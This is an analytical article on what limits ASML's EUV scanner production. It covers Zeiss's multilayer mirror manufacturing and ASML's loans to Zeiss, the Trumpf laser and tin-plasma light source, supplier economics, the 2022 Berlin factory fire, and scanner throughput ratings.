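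The campus could eventually hold up to 20,000 people. That would double ASML's workforce in the region, according to Hsiao (2026) in *ASML chooses Netherlands for major expansion after warning it could build abroad*, which gives the company's worldwide staff as more than 44,500. Suppliers also expect to need tens of thousands more workers, and many suppliers will be looking for the same technicians as ASML.

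ASML announced about 1,700 job cuts in January 2026, most of them in the Netherlands, according to Xinhua's *ASML starts building new manufacturing campus to meet growing demand* (2026). The cuts probably did little harm to production. ASML recorded the cost of reorganising its technology and IT departments mainly under research and development, which suggests that most of the jobs were outside the factory.

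ASML's factory needs skilled technicians more than scientists. *EUV System Dismantle Technician*, another ASML job advertisement, requires a Dutch vocational qualification in a field such as mechatronics or car engineering, or a slightly lower one with two to three years of experience. The technicians work in two shifts, with one working weekend every four weeks. ASML could probably shorten the cycle further by adding a night shift, but it would have to find more technicians. US export rules limit whom it can hire, because the job gives access to controlled technology and applicants must be legally allowed to work with it. Shorter tests have an advantage over longer working hours because they reduce the labour each machine needs.

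## The Zeiss mirrors inside every scanner

ASML can shorten its own assembly and testing, but every additional scanner needs a set of optics from Carl Zeiss SMT, Zeiss's semiconductor arm. Making a set takes many months, probably two or three times as long as the scanner spends in ASML's factory. No other company makes these optics, and Zeiss sells them only to ASML.

### Why glass lenses don't work

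EUV light has enough energy to knock electrons out of the atoms of any material, and a sheet of glass a thousandth of a millimetre thick absorbs nearly all of it. Glass also barely bends EUV light, so even a perfectly transparent lens would be almost useless.

Ordinary mirrors don't work either, because a single polished surface reflects well under 1% of EUV light that hits it head-on. Zeiss therefore coats its mirrors with alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary between the two materials reflects a little light. One pair of layers is about 7 nm thick, or half a wavelength, so light that reflects one pair deeper travels about one wavelength further and comes back in step with the rest. These weak reflections add up, so 40 to 50 pairs reflect about 70% of the light.

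That still means losing 30% at every mirror. The projection optics of a low-NA scanner contain six mirrors, and only about 12% of the light that enters them reaches the wafer. Before that, the light has already lost much of its strength in the illuminator, a group of mirrors that shapes the beam, and at the mask. After ten reflections, about 3% is left:

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

Small improvements in the coating therefore have a large effect. If every mirror reflected 71% instead of 70%, about 15% more light would reach the wafer. Designers also use as few mirrors as possible to limit these losses. With only six, each mirror has to correct more of the errors in the image, which requires complicated curved surfaces that are harder to polish than a sphere.

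### How smooth a mirror has to be

A common rule in optics is that an image is close to perfect if the total error in the light's path is below one fourteenth of the wavelength. For EUV that is just under 1 nm. A bump on a mirror counts twice, because it shortens the path both on the way in and on the way out. If the errors of the six mirrors are random, they add up as follows:

total error = 2 × surface error × √6

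Each surface can then be off by an average of about 0.2 nm, roughly the width of an atom. Chipmakers need a better image than this rule requires. A total error of one fiftieth of the wavelength would require each surface to be accurate to between 0.05 and 0.06 nm. For 193 nm light, the same calculation allows errors 14 times larger, and errors on a lens can be larger still because a bump on glass changes the light's path by only about half its height.

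Zeiss's *More light for more details* says that if the company's high-NA mirrors were as large as Germany, its instruments would have to measure them to within 100 micrometres, about the thickness of a sheet of paper. For a mirror between half a metre and a metre across, that scales down to between 0.06 and 0.11 nm, which fits the estimate above.

### From a block of glass to a finished set

The mirror absorbs almost a third of the light that hits it, so it is made from a glass or glass-ceramic that hardly expands when it warms up. A 10 cm block of ordinary silica glass, which expands much less than window glass, grows about 50 nm thicker for every degree of warming, roughly a thousand times the permitted surface error. Manufacturers adjust the composition of mirror glass so that its expansion is almost zero at the temperature inside the scanner.

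Technicians grind the block close to its final shape, then polish it in ever finer steps with computer-controlled tools. They have to get the overall curve right and remove fine roughness, which scatters light out of the beam. Each mirror loses roughly (4π × roughness / wavelength)² of the light to scattering, which is about 8% for a roughness of 0.3 nm and less than 1% for 0.1 nm.

Polishing tools press on the glass and cannot reliably remove the last errors, so manufacturers put the mirror in a vacuum chamber and aim a narrow beam of ions at it to knock atoms off the surface. A computer uses a map of the remaining errors to hold the beam longer over the high spots. Technicians then measure the mirror again and repeat the correction until the shape is good enough. The number of rounds depends on how well the earlier steps went, so production time varies.

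Next, machines in another vacuum chamber coat the mirror with molybdenum layers a little under 3 nm thick and silicon layers about 4 nm thick. The mirrors for high-NA scanners have more than a hundred layers in all. A full stack is about 350 nm thick, so a 0.1% difference in thickness between two parts of the mirror would change the surface height by 0.35 nm. Repositioning the mirrors can correct some of this error, but only if it varies smoothly. The coating also stresses the glass and bends it slightly, so the polishers have to allow for that in advance.

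Finally, Zeiss mounts the mirrors in a frame with sensors and motors that hold them in position, then tests the complete system. A standard illuminator alone has 15,000 parts and weighs 1.5 tons, according to Zeiss's *Extremely precise, extremely successful* (2025). The projection optics for high-NA machines have more than 40,000 parts and weigh about 12 tons, seven times as much as the standard version.

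Public figures for the total production time are rough. Zeiss gives about a year for a high-NA mirror. For standard optics, the best available figure is from 2022, when Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said it took more than 12 months "to make the lens", according to *ASML is the Next Bottle Neck in Chip Manufacturing*, a TechPowerUp news post by TheLostSwede. (People in the industry often call the whole optical system a lens, even when it consists of mirrors.) Zeiss may have become faster since then. Van Gerven (2026), in *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*, writes only that EUV mirrors take months.

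Because each set takes so long to make, Zeiss has many unfinished sets in its factories at any moment. If a set takes a year, Zeiss has about 65 in progress when it delivers 65 a year. To deliver 110 a year, it needs room, tools and money for 110 unfinished sets, including 660 projection mirrors.

### Why measuring machines and staff are hard to add

Zeiss has to measure the errors in a mirror before it can correct them. The usual instrument is an interferometer, which compares light reflected from the mirror with light from a known reference. Air disturbs this comparison because its effect on light changes with temperature. Over one metre, a temperature difference of a hundredth of a degree shifts the result by about 10 nm, around 200 times the size of the errors Zeiss is looking for. The most precise measurements therefore have to take place in a vacuum.

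To measure high-NA mirrors, Zeiss and ASML had to develop a new machine, which Zeiss calls the most complex it has ever built. It sits in a vacuum chamber 5 metres across and 10 metres long and weighs about 150 tons. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) reports that the machine has over 100,000 parts and that extra floor space does not shorten the months of machining and measuring. Standard mirrors are about half the size and a tenth of the weight, so their measuring machines are presumably smaller, but nobody sells such equipment off the shelf.

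A made-up example shows how measurement can limit output. Suppose each of the six mirrors in a set needs ten measurements, and each measurement occupies a measuring machine for two days, including the time for the temperature to settle. Zeiss would need 28 measuring machines to make 85 sets a year and 37 to make 110. If better polishing cut the number of measurements per mirror from ten to eight, 29 machines would be enough for 110 sets. Zeiss can therefore raise its output considerably without more measuring machines if it finishes mirrors in fewer rounds, but doing that depends on experience.

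Very small teams have some of the expertise in building measuring machines. In February 2024 Zeiss took over a site in Aachen from Philips Engineering Solutions, which had supplied Zeiss with optical measuring technology. Zeiss's *More space, more jobs* reports around 40 employees there, with plans for more.

Constructing new buildings can disrupt production, because digging and demolition cause vibrations that disturb the measuring instruments in the existing factory. Zeiss has to plan its building work around them, and it uses prefabricated parts to shorten the time on site. The new buildings also need heavy, rigid structures to keep out vibration, and clean-room ventilation and filters.

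Zeiss SMT's workforce tripled in seven years, growing about 17% a year, and has passed 7,500. But ASML wants 30% more low-NA scanners in 2027 and perhaps another 30% in 2028. If Zeiss's staff kept growing at 17%, output per employee would have to rise by about 11% a year to keep up. This is possible because many employees work in development or on other products, and those groups do not need to grow by 30%. About 1,500 worked on high-NA alone, and some could perhaps move to low-NA optics while high-NA orders remain low.

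New employees take time to become useful, however. ASML's *2025 annual report* describes engineers with the right expertise as scarce and usually not available from other industries, and adds that its suppliers have similar trouble finding and keeping people. Zeiss also depends on more than 1,200 partners of its own, which need to expand too.

### What ASML owns and what it lends

ASML has tied itself to Zeiss with a shareholding, loans and advance payments. ASML (2025) reports in its accounts that it owns 24.9% of Carl Zeiss SMT Holding, which owns all of Carl Zeiss SMT. The Zeiss group owns the rest of the holding company. ASML and Zeiss describe their alliance as "two companies, one business" and have had framework agreements since 1997.

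ASML does not control Zeiss SMT, and says it lacks the power to direct the activities that most affect Zeiss SMT's results. But under a 2021 agreement, both companies must approve certain investments in the lithography business. The price ASML pays for optics depends on how well both companies do in lithography that year. ASML must also pay more in advance if Zeiss SMT's cash flow falls below a certain level, and finance Zeiss SMT's investments when they exceed agreed thresholds.

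At the end of 2025, ASML valued its loans to Zeiss SMT at €1,907.5 million, up from €1,440.8 million a year earlier. They consisted of four parts:

| Loan | Amount outstanding | Value in ASML's accounts | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 agreement | €839.1 million | €839.1 million | Ten years, up to 1% interest |
| 2024 agreement | €610.0 million | €527.1 million | Ten years, up to 1% interest |
| July 2025 | €444.0 million | €333.2 million | Interest-free, 7 or 15 years |
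| November 2025 | €212.5 million | €208.1 million | Interest-free, one year |

The widely reported figure of €1.91 billion is therefore correct, but Zeiss has to pay back closer to €2.1 billion. Accounting rules value a loan with below-market interest at less than its face amount because the lender gives up interest. Only the loans made under the terms the two companies agreed in May 2025 are interest-free, and the older agreements set a low rate of interest.

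Dropping the interest saves Zeiss little, at most €4.4 million a year on the July loan, because the old rate was capped at 1%. The new repayment terms are probably worth more. Zeiss repays nothing for the first three years. After that, its payments rise and fall with its revenue, within limits, so ASML has to wait longer for its money if scanner orders collapse.

ASML has good reason to accept this risk. It is the only customer for Zeiss's EUV mirrors, and a factory that makes them has little other use. Without support, Zeiss would bear the full cost if ASML overestimated demand, so it would probably build more cautiously. ASML bought €4.4 billion of goods and services from Zeiss SMT and its parent in 2025, up from €3.3 billion in 2023. Zeiss SMT's revenue was €5.1 billion in its financial year to September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so ASML accounts for well over four-fifths of its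 business.

The one-year loan was instead meant to help Zeiss meet obligations to its own suppliers, as was an earlier ASML loan of €169 million that Zeiss has repaid. This suggests that Zeiss was ordering materials and parts on a large scale before it was paid for finished optics. ASML's accounts also showed about €1.2 billion in advance payments at the end of 2025, though roughly €180 million of that was an accounting entry for the cheap loans.

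In the risk section of its annual report, ASML says that Zeiss SMT's production capacity limits the number of lithography systems ASML can make. If Zeiss could not produce optics for a long period, ASML says it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business. Zeiss can make the complete optics only in limited numbers, and only in Oberkochen and Wetzlar.

This statement is strong evidence that ASML depends on Zeiss, but weaker evidence that a mirror shortage held back EUV output in 2025, because companies use risk sections to warn investors about anything that might go wrong. The statement also covers DUV machines, and ASML does not say how many systems Zeiss could supply.

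### New factories in Oberkochen and Wetzlar

Zeiss's main lithography factory is on the southern edge of its operations in Oberkochen, a small town in Baden-Württemberg. Zeiss broke ground there in 2001 and has steadily enlarged the site since. The current expansion began in May 2022, when chipmakers were ordering far more machines than ASML could deliver. At one point, Zeiss had six large construction projects underway at the site.

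| Date | Site | Change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Oberkochen | Ground broken for about 25,000 square metres of extra space |
| February 2024 | Aachen | Takeover of a team that builds measuring machines |
| Autumn 2025 | Roßdorf | 300 square metres of clean room for mask equipment |
| July 2026 | Oberkochen | Staff move into the first new office building |
| No public date | Oberkochen | Remaining buildings open in stages |
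| No public date | Wetzlar | New factory for optics, coating and assembly |

The building that opened in July 2026 is an office building, according to Zeiss (2026), so it does not add any production. Tom's Hardware had reported it as the first new building of an expansion at the site that limits ASML's output. The company restaurant was due to open soon after, and the other buildings in stages. Zeiss did not say when the new halls would start making mirrors or how many more sets they would allow.

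The 25,000 square metres also include space other than factory floor. The 2026 announcement refers to "production and production-related areas", whereas an earlier Zeiss article quoted the company's head of infrastructure promising more than 25,000 square metres of "production space".

In Wetzlar, about 50 km north of Frankfurt, Zeiss has made DUV optics for more than 20 years. It is building a second factory in the town's Dillfeld industrial park, with several thousand square metres of flexible space. If the new factory takes over DUV work from Oberkochen, Zeiss could use the freed Oberkochen staff and clean rooms for EUV, though it has not announced this. The other sites matter less for scanner output. At its research site in Roßdorf, Zeiss works on equipment for inspecting and repairing masks, and the new building in Jena will house that business, microscopy and other parts of the company.

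As Wennink described in 2022, once a building is ready, Zeiss still has to order production equipment and hire people before it can start making optics, which take more than a year. In Oberkochen, four years passed between the start of construction and the first occupied offices. If Zeiss started a new factory today, it would probably not deliver its first optics until around 2030 or 2031. Any increase in output in 2027 or 2028 has to come from existing factories and buildings that are already well advanced.

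### The shortage of immersion scanners in early 2026

ASML started 2026 with weak sales of DUV immersion scanners because it had given Zeiss too low a forecast. In 2025 it had Zeiss prepare for far fewer of these scanners than customers later wanted, as Dassen explained on the July call that Statementdog transcribed.

He did not say why the forecast had been so low, but China is a likely reason. DUV sales fell 6% in 2025, mainly because of lower sales there, according to StatementDog's transcript and summary of the 2025 results call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. ASML expected China's share of its business to fall further in 2026.

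Newsquawk's *ASML (ASML NA) CFO says low end of 2026 sales forecast range* reports that ASML raised its forecast because of strong demand for immersion scanners, with the increase coming from outside China. Dassen said ASML could meet this demand by working with Zeiss to raise production.

By July he expected ASML to ship about 130 immersion scanners for the whole year, roughly as many as in 2025, with far more in the second half than in the first. The company planned to increase immersion capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 170 machines, and was considering another 30% increase in 2028, to about 220.

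The shortage arose because ASML's forecast was too low; Zeiss had prepared for the number ASML gave it. Because production takes so long, the mistake led to months of lost deliveries. Customers could not make up for this with more EUV machines, since a leading-edge fab needs immersion scanners for most of its layers.

The recovery took place within a year, which is encouraging for ASML's plans. Zeiss probably managed this because it still had the equipment, trained staff and perhaps partly finished lenses from when it was producing more. But returning to a previous level is much easier than exceeding it, and immersion lenses are made from different materials and by different methods than EUV mirrors. The increases planned for 2027 and 2028 will be harder, because ASML wants 30% more of both kinds of optics at the same time.

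ASML runs the same risk of a wrong forecast with EUV optics, and it has to predict the mix of models as well as the total. Dassen said sales of the older NXE:3600D would practically end in 2026 because that model uses a specific component. The transcript garbles the component's name, but he almost certainly meant a projection optics unit from Zeiss. If so, ASML cannot use optics made for one model to fill a shortage in another.

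### Is Zeiss still a bottleneck?

In August 2026 a Zeiss executive told Bloomberg that the company was in a good position to meet rising demand and could expand further if necessary. Van Gerven, who covered the interview for the Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips, wrote that Zeiss had already been a bottleneck for EUV scanners twice. The first time was in the late 2010s, when EUV became ready for volume production and chipmakers ordered more machines than Zeiss could equip. The second was during the pandemic chip boom.

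In 2022 Wennink explained the second shortage. He said that ASML needed to increase its capacity by "significantly more than 50 per cent", but that Zeiss could not raise production that fast and would have to build new clean rooms.

Zeiss is better prepared this time. In the late 2010s it had never made EUV optics in large numbers, and in 2022 it had only just begun its expansion. Since then it has kept investing, even while sales of low-NA scanners were flat. ASML has to finance Zeiss SMT's investments only above an agreed level, and its loans to the company grew by about €470 million in 2025 alone, so Zeiss must have been spending heavily. It was probably also preparing for ASML's old goal of 90 low-NA machines a year. If most of that capacity exists, the 65 machines of 2026 and the 85 planned for 2027 are achievable.

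ASML may also have entered 2026 with some optics in stock. Its purchases from Zeiss rose by 12% in 2025, although it sold only two more low-NA machines than the year before and its DUV sales fell. Higher prices for newer optics could explain the increase just as well. If ASML is drawing on stock, its 2026 deliveries overstate how many sets of optics Zeiss can make in a year.

The executive's assurance deserves some caution because Zeiss has an interest in reassuring ASML's customers, and "can scale further" doesn't specify how fast. In April, heise online still described ASML's growth as limited because it could increase production only gradually and depended on suppliers such as Zeiss. Both descriptions can be right, because Zeiss can almost certainly make 130 or 150 sets a year eventually but may not reach that rate by 2028.

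Timing is the main difficulty for 2028. If a set of optics takes a year and the scanner then spends 15 or 16 weeks at ASML, Zeiss has to start the mirrors about 16 months before the scanner ships. It would have started the optics for the first machines of 2028 in autumn 2026, and would have to start those for the last ones by about September 2027. (If standard optics now take only eight months, each of these dates moves back by four months.)

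Zeiss could therefore still add sets for 2028 if ASML orders them in the first half of 2027 and the necessary machines and staff are already in place. ASML plans to update its long-term outlook on 10 June 2027. By then, Zeiss should have begun the optics for most of the scanners due in 2028, so an increase first announced that day would mostly affect deliveries in 2029.

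## The light source and the other suppliers that have no substitute

Besides Zeiss mirrors, a scanner needs a light source, a laser to power it, and stages to hold the mask and the wafer. ASML makes some of these modules and buys others, and most have only one maker in the world. A shortage of any one module delays the whole scanner.

### Making light from tin

The source heats tin until it gives off light at 13.5 nm, because no lamp or ordinary laser produces enough light at that wavelength to make chips. A droplet generator melts the tin and forces it through a fine nozzle. The droplets are 25 to 30 micrometres wide, less than half the width of a hair, and fly through a near-vacuum at about 70 metres a second.

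A weak laser pulse hits each droplet and flattens it into a disc. A few microseconds later, a much stronger pulse from a carbon-dioxide laser turns the disc into a plasma about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. The plasma gives off EUV light in all directions. A curved mirror called the collector catches part of the light and focuses it on the entrance to the scanner's optics. ASML says this happens 60,000 times a second in the latest commercial sources.

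The shaping pulse is needed because the main laser's beam is wider than a droplet, so most of its energy would otherwise miss the tin. Even so, the process is inefficient. A 40-kilowatt laser firing at 60,000 droplets a second puts about two-thirds of a joule into each one. If the source delivers 500 watts of usable EUV light, only a little over 1% of the laser's power reaches the scanner.

A source that runs without a break uses about 300 to 500 grams of tin a day in droplets of this size. Some of that tin would settle on the collector and make it reflect less, so hydrogen gas in the source slows the debris and carries much of it away. Collectors still wear out. heise online's *EUV Lithography* names splattering tin as one reason EUV took years to become ready for production. The problem could return in ASML's next design, which will use 100,000 droplets a second and hit each one with two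 shaping pulses and a main pulse.

Zeiss makes the collectors as well as the scanner's other mirrors, so it has to supply replacement mirrors for machines in the field while increasing production for new machines.

### Why ASML bought Cymer

After the one-watt prototype of 2010, engineers raised the power of the source to 10, 50 and then 100 watts. ASML particularly credits flattening the droplets and stopping light from the plasma from travelling back into the laser and disturbing it. The second advance made stronger and steadier pulses possible.

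Chipmakers had little reason to buy many EUV scanners while the light sources were so weak, because a machine that exposes only a few wafers an hour costs too much per chip, even if it prints very fine patterns.

ASML's source supplier in those years was Cymer, an independent company in San Diego that also sold lasers for DUV scanners to ASML and its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon. The EUV source was an expensive development project with one customer for Cymer, but ASML's whole next generation of machines depended on it, so ASML could justify spending much more on it than Cymer could. ASML announced in October 2012 that it would buy Cymer for about €1.95 billion, and completed the purchase in May 2013.

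The source reached the 250 watts needed for volume production only in 2018, five years after ASML bought Cymer. The purchase didn't produce a quick solution, though nobody can know how long an independent Cymer would have taken. ASML had no other supplier to turn to. Gigaphoton, a Japanese laser maker, also developed an EUV source, but chipmakers have never used it in volume production.

ASML now decides for itself how fast to expand source production in San Diego. It still depends on another company for the laser.

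### Trumpf's laser

Trumpf, a family-owned machine and laser maker in Ditzingen near Stuttgart, builds the carbon-dioxide laser. *Trumpf and the Laser Inside Every EUV Machine* (Frontier | Winston, 2026) describes Trumpf as ASML's only supplier of the laser since 2005. Each scanner needs one, which has about 450,000 parts and takes around ten weeks to assemble.

Trumpf's ten-week assembly time for a laser is short compared with the many months that Zeiss needs for a set of optics. To deliver 48 lasers a year, Trumpf needs about nine in assembly at any time, and for 110 it would need about 21. Once it has the floor space, technicians and parts, it should be able to respond to a change of plan much faster than Zeiss, though obtaining the parts probably takes longer than assembling them.

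Trumpf's other businesses have been doing badly. Its total sales fell from €5.4 billion in the year to June 2023 to €4.3 billion in the year to June 2025, and its operating profit fell from €501 million to €59 million in the final year. EUV brought in €724 million, about 17% of sales. This weakness could help ASML, because Trumpf may have experienced workers and space to move to EUV. But it leaves less money for expansion, and Trumpf has cut its workforce from 19,000 to about 17,000 since mid-2024.

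TRUMPF (2025) announced that it had successfully tested a new laser for ASML's next generation of scanners and would begin series production in 2026. The laser weighs over 20 tons, according to Defense and Munitions' *ASML honors TRUMPF for new EUV laser*. ASML expects it to provide more power, use less energy and break down less often. The changeover is probably a greater risk than the ten weeks of assembly, because starting production of a new laser while raising output of the old one is harder than doing either alone.

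Lasers show little sign of limiting scanner output now. In the risk section of its annual report, ASML names only Zeiss as a supplier whose capacity limits its output. If lasers ran short, ASML would have no quick alternative. Trumpf says its EUV technology took more than 40 years of research and over 20 years of work with ASML (Kuo, 2026, *Trumpf builds EUV moat with 40 years of chip tech*).

### Stages, clamps and vacuum vessels

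The remaining large modules hold and move things. ASML makes several of them in its own factories, some of which came with companies it bought.

| Module | Maker | Location | Relationship with ASML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Cymer | San Diego | Owned since 2013 |
| Drive laser | Trumpf | Ditzingen, Germany | Independent |
| Collector and other mirrors | Zeiss | Germany | ASML owns 24.9% of the optics business |
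| Mask stage | ASML | Wilton, Connecticut | Owned since 2001 |
| Wafer stage | ASML, with many bought-in parts | Veldhoven | Own production |
| Wafer clamps and tables, mask chucks, mirror blocks | Former Berliner Glas | Berlin | Owned since 2020 |
| Frames, vacuum vessels, wafer handling | VDL and others | Mainly the Netherlands | Independent |

The wafer clamp is one small part that is hard to replace. An EUV scanner operates in a vacuum, so it can't hold the wafer by suction as a DUV scanner can. It uses an electrostatic clamp instead, which holds the wafer with an electric charge. The clamp has to be extremely flat, because any bump would push part of the wafer out of focus.

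VDL, an industrial group from Eindhoven, is one of ASML's largest suppliers. ASML (2024) describes its suppliers as a network rather than a chain because they also supply each other. Some receive parts from ASML, build them into a module and send it back. A shortage at one company can therefore stop work at another that has everything else it needs.

ASML counts 5,100 suppliers in all, presumably including companies that provide services and general goods. TheLostSwede reported a count, based on Wennink's remarks in 2022, of about 700 component suppliers, 200 of them critical. Those 200 matter most for estimating scanner output.

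ASML describes its policy in many cases as "single sourcing, dual competence". This appears to mean that one company makes a part while ASML ensures that someone else knows how to make it. ASML says EUV parts are so complex and specialised that using several suppliers often makes no economic sense. A second supplier would need its own expensive equipment to make perhaps 30 or 40 modules a year.

### The smallest supplier sets the pace

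Over a long period, the number of scanners ASML can build is limited by a simple rule:

scanners per year = the smallest value, among all parts, of (parts delivered per year / parts needed per scanner)

If every supplier can support 110 scanners a year except one that can support 80, ASML can build only 80. Expanding the others doesn't raise output until that supplier catches up.

Stocks of parts can hide the problem for a while. Suppose ASML builds 85 scanners a year, one supplier makes only 70 a year of a module that each scanner needs, and ASML starts with 20 spare modules. ASML uses 15 spares a year, so it can deliver scanners at the full rate for 16 months. Then output falls to 70 a year. If the supplier needs 18 months to expand, it has to begin before the shortage reduces ASML's deliveries.

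ASML needs some stock even when every supplier has enough capacity. If each of 200 critical suppliers delivered on time in 99% of cases, and their delays were unrelated, all 200 would be on time in only 13% of cases. If each delivered on time in 99.9% of cases, that figure would rise to 82%.

ASML misjudged its parts orders in 2020, and those orders largely determined how many EUV machines it could build in 2021, even though demand had recovered by then. In January 2021 it was shortening its cycle time and could have assembled more machines. But *ASML smashes sales record after shipping 100th EUV system* (2021) quotes Dassen as saying that the limiting factor that year would be the orders ASML had placed with suppliers, which it had adjusted during the pandemic. ASML missed its EUV target that year.

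A year later, by contrast, ASML wanted more parts, but some suppliers couldn't get the materials to make them. Wennink wrote in ASML's *Annual Report 2022* that these shortages had kept suppliers from delivering what they had agreed to.

### Why suppliers hesitate to expand

Many of ASML's suppliers had expected to grow by 25% in 2025, but their business shrank by a double-digit percentage, according to *ASML's Herman Boom urges suppliers to invest more in knowledge and engineering* (Raaijmakers, 2025), a report on a conference of suppliers in the Eindhoven region.

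This happened in a year when ASML's own sales rose by almost 16%. One likely reason is that ASML sold fewer but more expensive machines. It sold 327 lithography systems, down 22% from 418, and a company that makes frames or cables earns little extra when ASML raises the price of a scanner. ASML may also have been using up parts it had bought earlier.

At that conference, ASML's head of procurement, Herman Boom, told suppliers to invest for the next period of growth. ASML was also pressing them hard to cut prices, which left them less money to invest. Boom was right about demand, but after 2025 suppliers had good reason to wait for firm orders.

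A made-up example shows why waiting to expand can make sense for a supplier but be very costly for ASML. Suppose a company needs to spend €40 million to raise its output from 65 modules a year to 110, and earns €300,000 on each. If ASML buys all 45 extra modules each year, the investment pays for itself in about three years. If ASML buys only 15, it takes almost nine. Few other customers would want a module designed for an EUV scanner, so the supplier couldn't easily sell the other 30 elsewhere.

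A missing module can hold up a whole scanner. ASML makes a gross profit of about €120 million on each scanner, assuming a price of €230 million and the company's overall margin of 52.8%. That profit is 400 times what the supplier earns on the module. The delay would usually only postpone ASML's profit, but ASML still has far more reason than the supplier to pay for spare capacity.

ASML could do this by guaranteeing to buy a minimum number of modules, paying in advance or lending money, as it does with Zeiss. It also offers technical help. The opinion piece *Assertive, aggressive ASML* (Raaijmakers, 2025) says the company keeps a few hundred specialists to support suppliers, and argues that those who dare to invest will benefit too.

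Longer-term orders from chipmakers would make it safer for ASML to give its suppliers guarantees. If the customers now asking for scanners as far ahead as 2030 sign binding orders, ASML can make commitments that last long enough for suppliers to recover the cost of new equipment. Forecasts alone would leave ASML or its suppliers bearing the risk that demand falls.

### The Berlin fire of January 2022

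During the night of 2 January 2022, a fire broke out at ASML's factory in Berlin, the only site that made its EUV wafer clamps in volume. An automatic cleaning system caught fire on the second floor, and about 200 square metres burned, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AMSL CEO despite significant damage Berlin fire won't impact 2022 output*. Firefighters put the fire out within a couple of hours. ASML (2022) announced the next morning that nobody was hurt.

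Within four days of the fire, ASML had resumed production in parts of the affected buildings and restarted work on DUV components. The fire had damaged part of the area where ASML made EUV wafer clamps, and the company was still working out how to restore it (ASML, 2022). ASML was concerned about machines already in use as well as new ones, since customers need replacement clamps.

By 19 January, just over two weeks after the damage occurred, ASML (2022) expected no significant effect on the number of systems it would make that year. Wennink spoke of "significant damage" but credited the staff in Berlin, Veldhoven and Wilton with finding ways around it. ASML did not say when clamp production would fully recover.

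That confidence was largely justified. ASML shipped 54 EUV scanners in 2022, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *ASML Holding N.V. Q4 FY2022 Earnings Call*, against a target of about 55. The material shortages at other suppliers could easily explain a difference of one machine. The fire did cost money, and ASML's *Q4 2022 financial results* mention an insurance settlement.

Delayed revenue from EUV scanners is enough, without any effect from the fire, to explain why ASML's sales grew by 13.8% in 2022 instead of the 20% it had forecast after it. The shortfall was just under €1.2 billion. ASML had expected skipped factory tests to push revenue from six scanners into 2023, but it ended 2022 having shipped 14 more than it had recognised as revenue. The eight extra scanners, at that year's average of €175 million each, come to €1.4 billion.

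The scanner count may understate the damage. If ASML built new machines with clamps it would otherwise have kept as spares, customers could have waited longer for repairs. ASML also had some luck, because the fire destroyed only part of the clamp area and came at the start of January, which left almost a full year to catch up.

ASML also owned the factory, so it could send its own engineers and decide which work to do elsewhere. A 2019 fire at an independent supplier, Prodrive in Eindhoven, did reduce ASML's production that year, according to eeNews Europe's *Fire hits ASML Berlin factory*. The fire may be part of why ASML fell four EUV scanners short of its 2019 target, though it is unclear how much of the damage affected EUV. A serious fire at Trumpf's laser factory would probably be worse than either fire, because ASML has no laser factory of its own to take over the work.

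## More wafers from each scanner

ASML's suppliers limit how many scanners it can build, but the company can also add printing capacity by making each scanner faster. It does this with every new model, and increasingly with upgrades to machines that customers already own. EUV capacity therefore grows faster than the number of scanners.

### Rated throughput by model

ASML rates each model in wafers per hour, counting a wafer once for every EUV pass. The rating depends on the dose, which is the light energy the scanner delivers to each square centimetre of resist, in millijoules (mJ/cm²). A higher dose takes longer to deliver, so ratings at different doses are not comparable.

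| Low-NA model | Rated wafers per hour | Dose (mJ/cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 125 | 20 |
| NXE:3400C | 170 | 20 |
| NXE:3400C | 135 | 30 |
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 30 |
| NXE:3800E, first version | 195 | 30 |
| NXE:3800E, second version | 220 | 30 |
| NXE:3800E, since April 2026 | 230 | Presumably 30 |
| NXE:3800F, from 2027 | 260 | Presumably 30 |

At the same dose, the NXE:3600D is almost 20% faster than its predecessor, the NXE:3400C, in line with the 15% to 20% improvement given in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C* gives two speed ratings for the older model, and the higher one makes it look faster than the 3600D because it is for a different dose.

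In April 2026, ASML (2026) raised the 3800E's rating from 220 to 230 wafers per hour and the planned 3800F's from 250 to 260. Many published tables still show the older figures. These ratings are for a scanner running without interruption, so fabs get fewer wafers in practice.

### How light, dose and stage speed set the pace

The time a scanner needs for each wafer has two parts:

seconds per wafer = handling time + exposure time

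Handling includes swapping wafers and moving from one field to the next. Exposure time rises with the dose and falls as more light reaches the wafer.

The 3400C's two ratings give a rough estimate of exposure and handling time. At 170 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 21.2 seconds, and at 135 it takes 26.7, so the extra 10 mJ/cm² adds 5.5 seconds. At 30 mJ/cm², exposure therefore takes about 16.5 seconds and handling about 10.

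Doubling the light would halve only the exposure time, so throughput would rise from 135 to about 195 wafers an hour. Even that increase requires faster stages, because the scanner prints each field by sweeping it through a narrow strip of light. With twice the light, the wafer must move through the strip twice as fast to receive the same dose. The mask must move four times as fast as the wafer, because its pattern is four times as large.

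A 3800E rated at 230 wafers an hour spends less than 16 seconds on each wafer. With the 3400C's handling time, it would need about three times as much light. ASML instead improved both the light source and the wafer handling. Van Gerven reported when the first 3800E shipped that it has a more efficient light source and the more powerful wafer stages ASML had developed for high-NA machines. It also has a new wafer handler.

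Chipmakers may use some of the additional light for higher doses. At 30 mJ/cm², only about 20 photons hit each square nanometre of resist, and they arrive at random. A square 13 nm across gets about 3,400 photons, and that number typically varies by 1.7% from one square to the next. For an 8 nm square, the variation is almost 3%. This variation makes defects more likely, and a higher dose reduces it. If a layer needed 50 mJ/cm² instead of 30, a 3800E would print roughly 170 wafers an hour instead of 230, assuming it gets twice as much light to the wafer as a 3400C.

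### The 1,000-watt source

ASML's EUV light source reached 250 watts in 2018. The company had a 500-watt prototype by 2022 and demonstrated 1,000 watts in April 2025. The largest gain came from hitting more tin droplets per second. When ASML announced the result in February 2026, its strongest source in industrial use, in high-NA scanners, delivered 600 watts, according to *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026).

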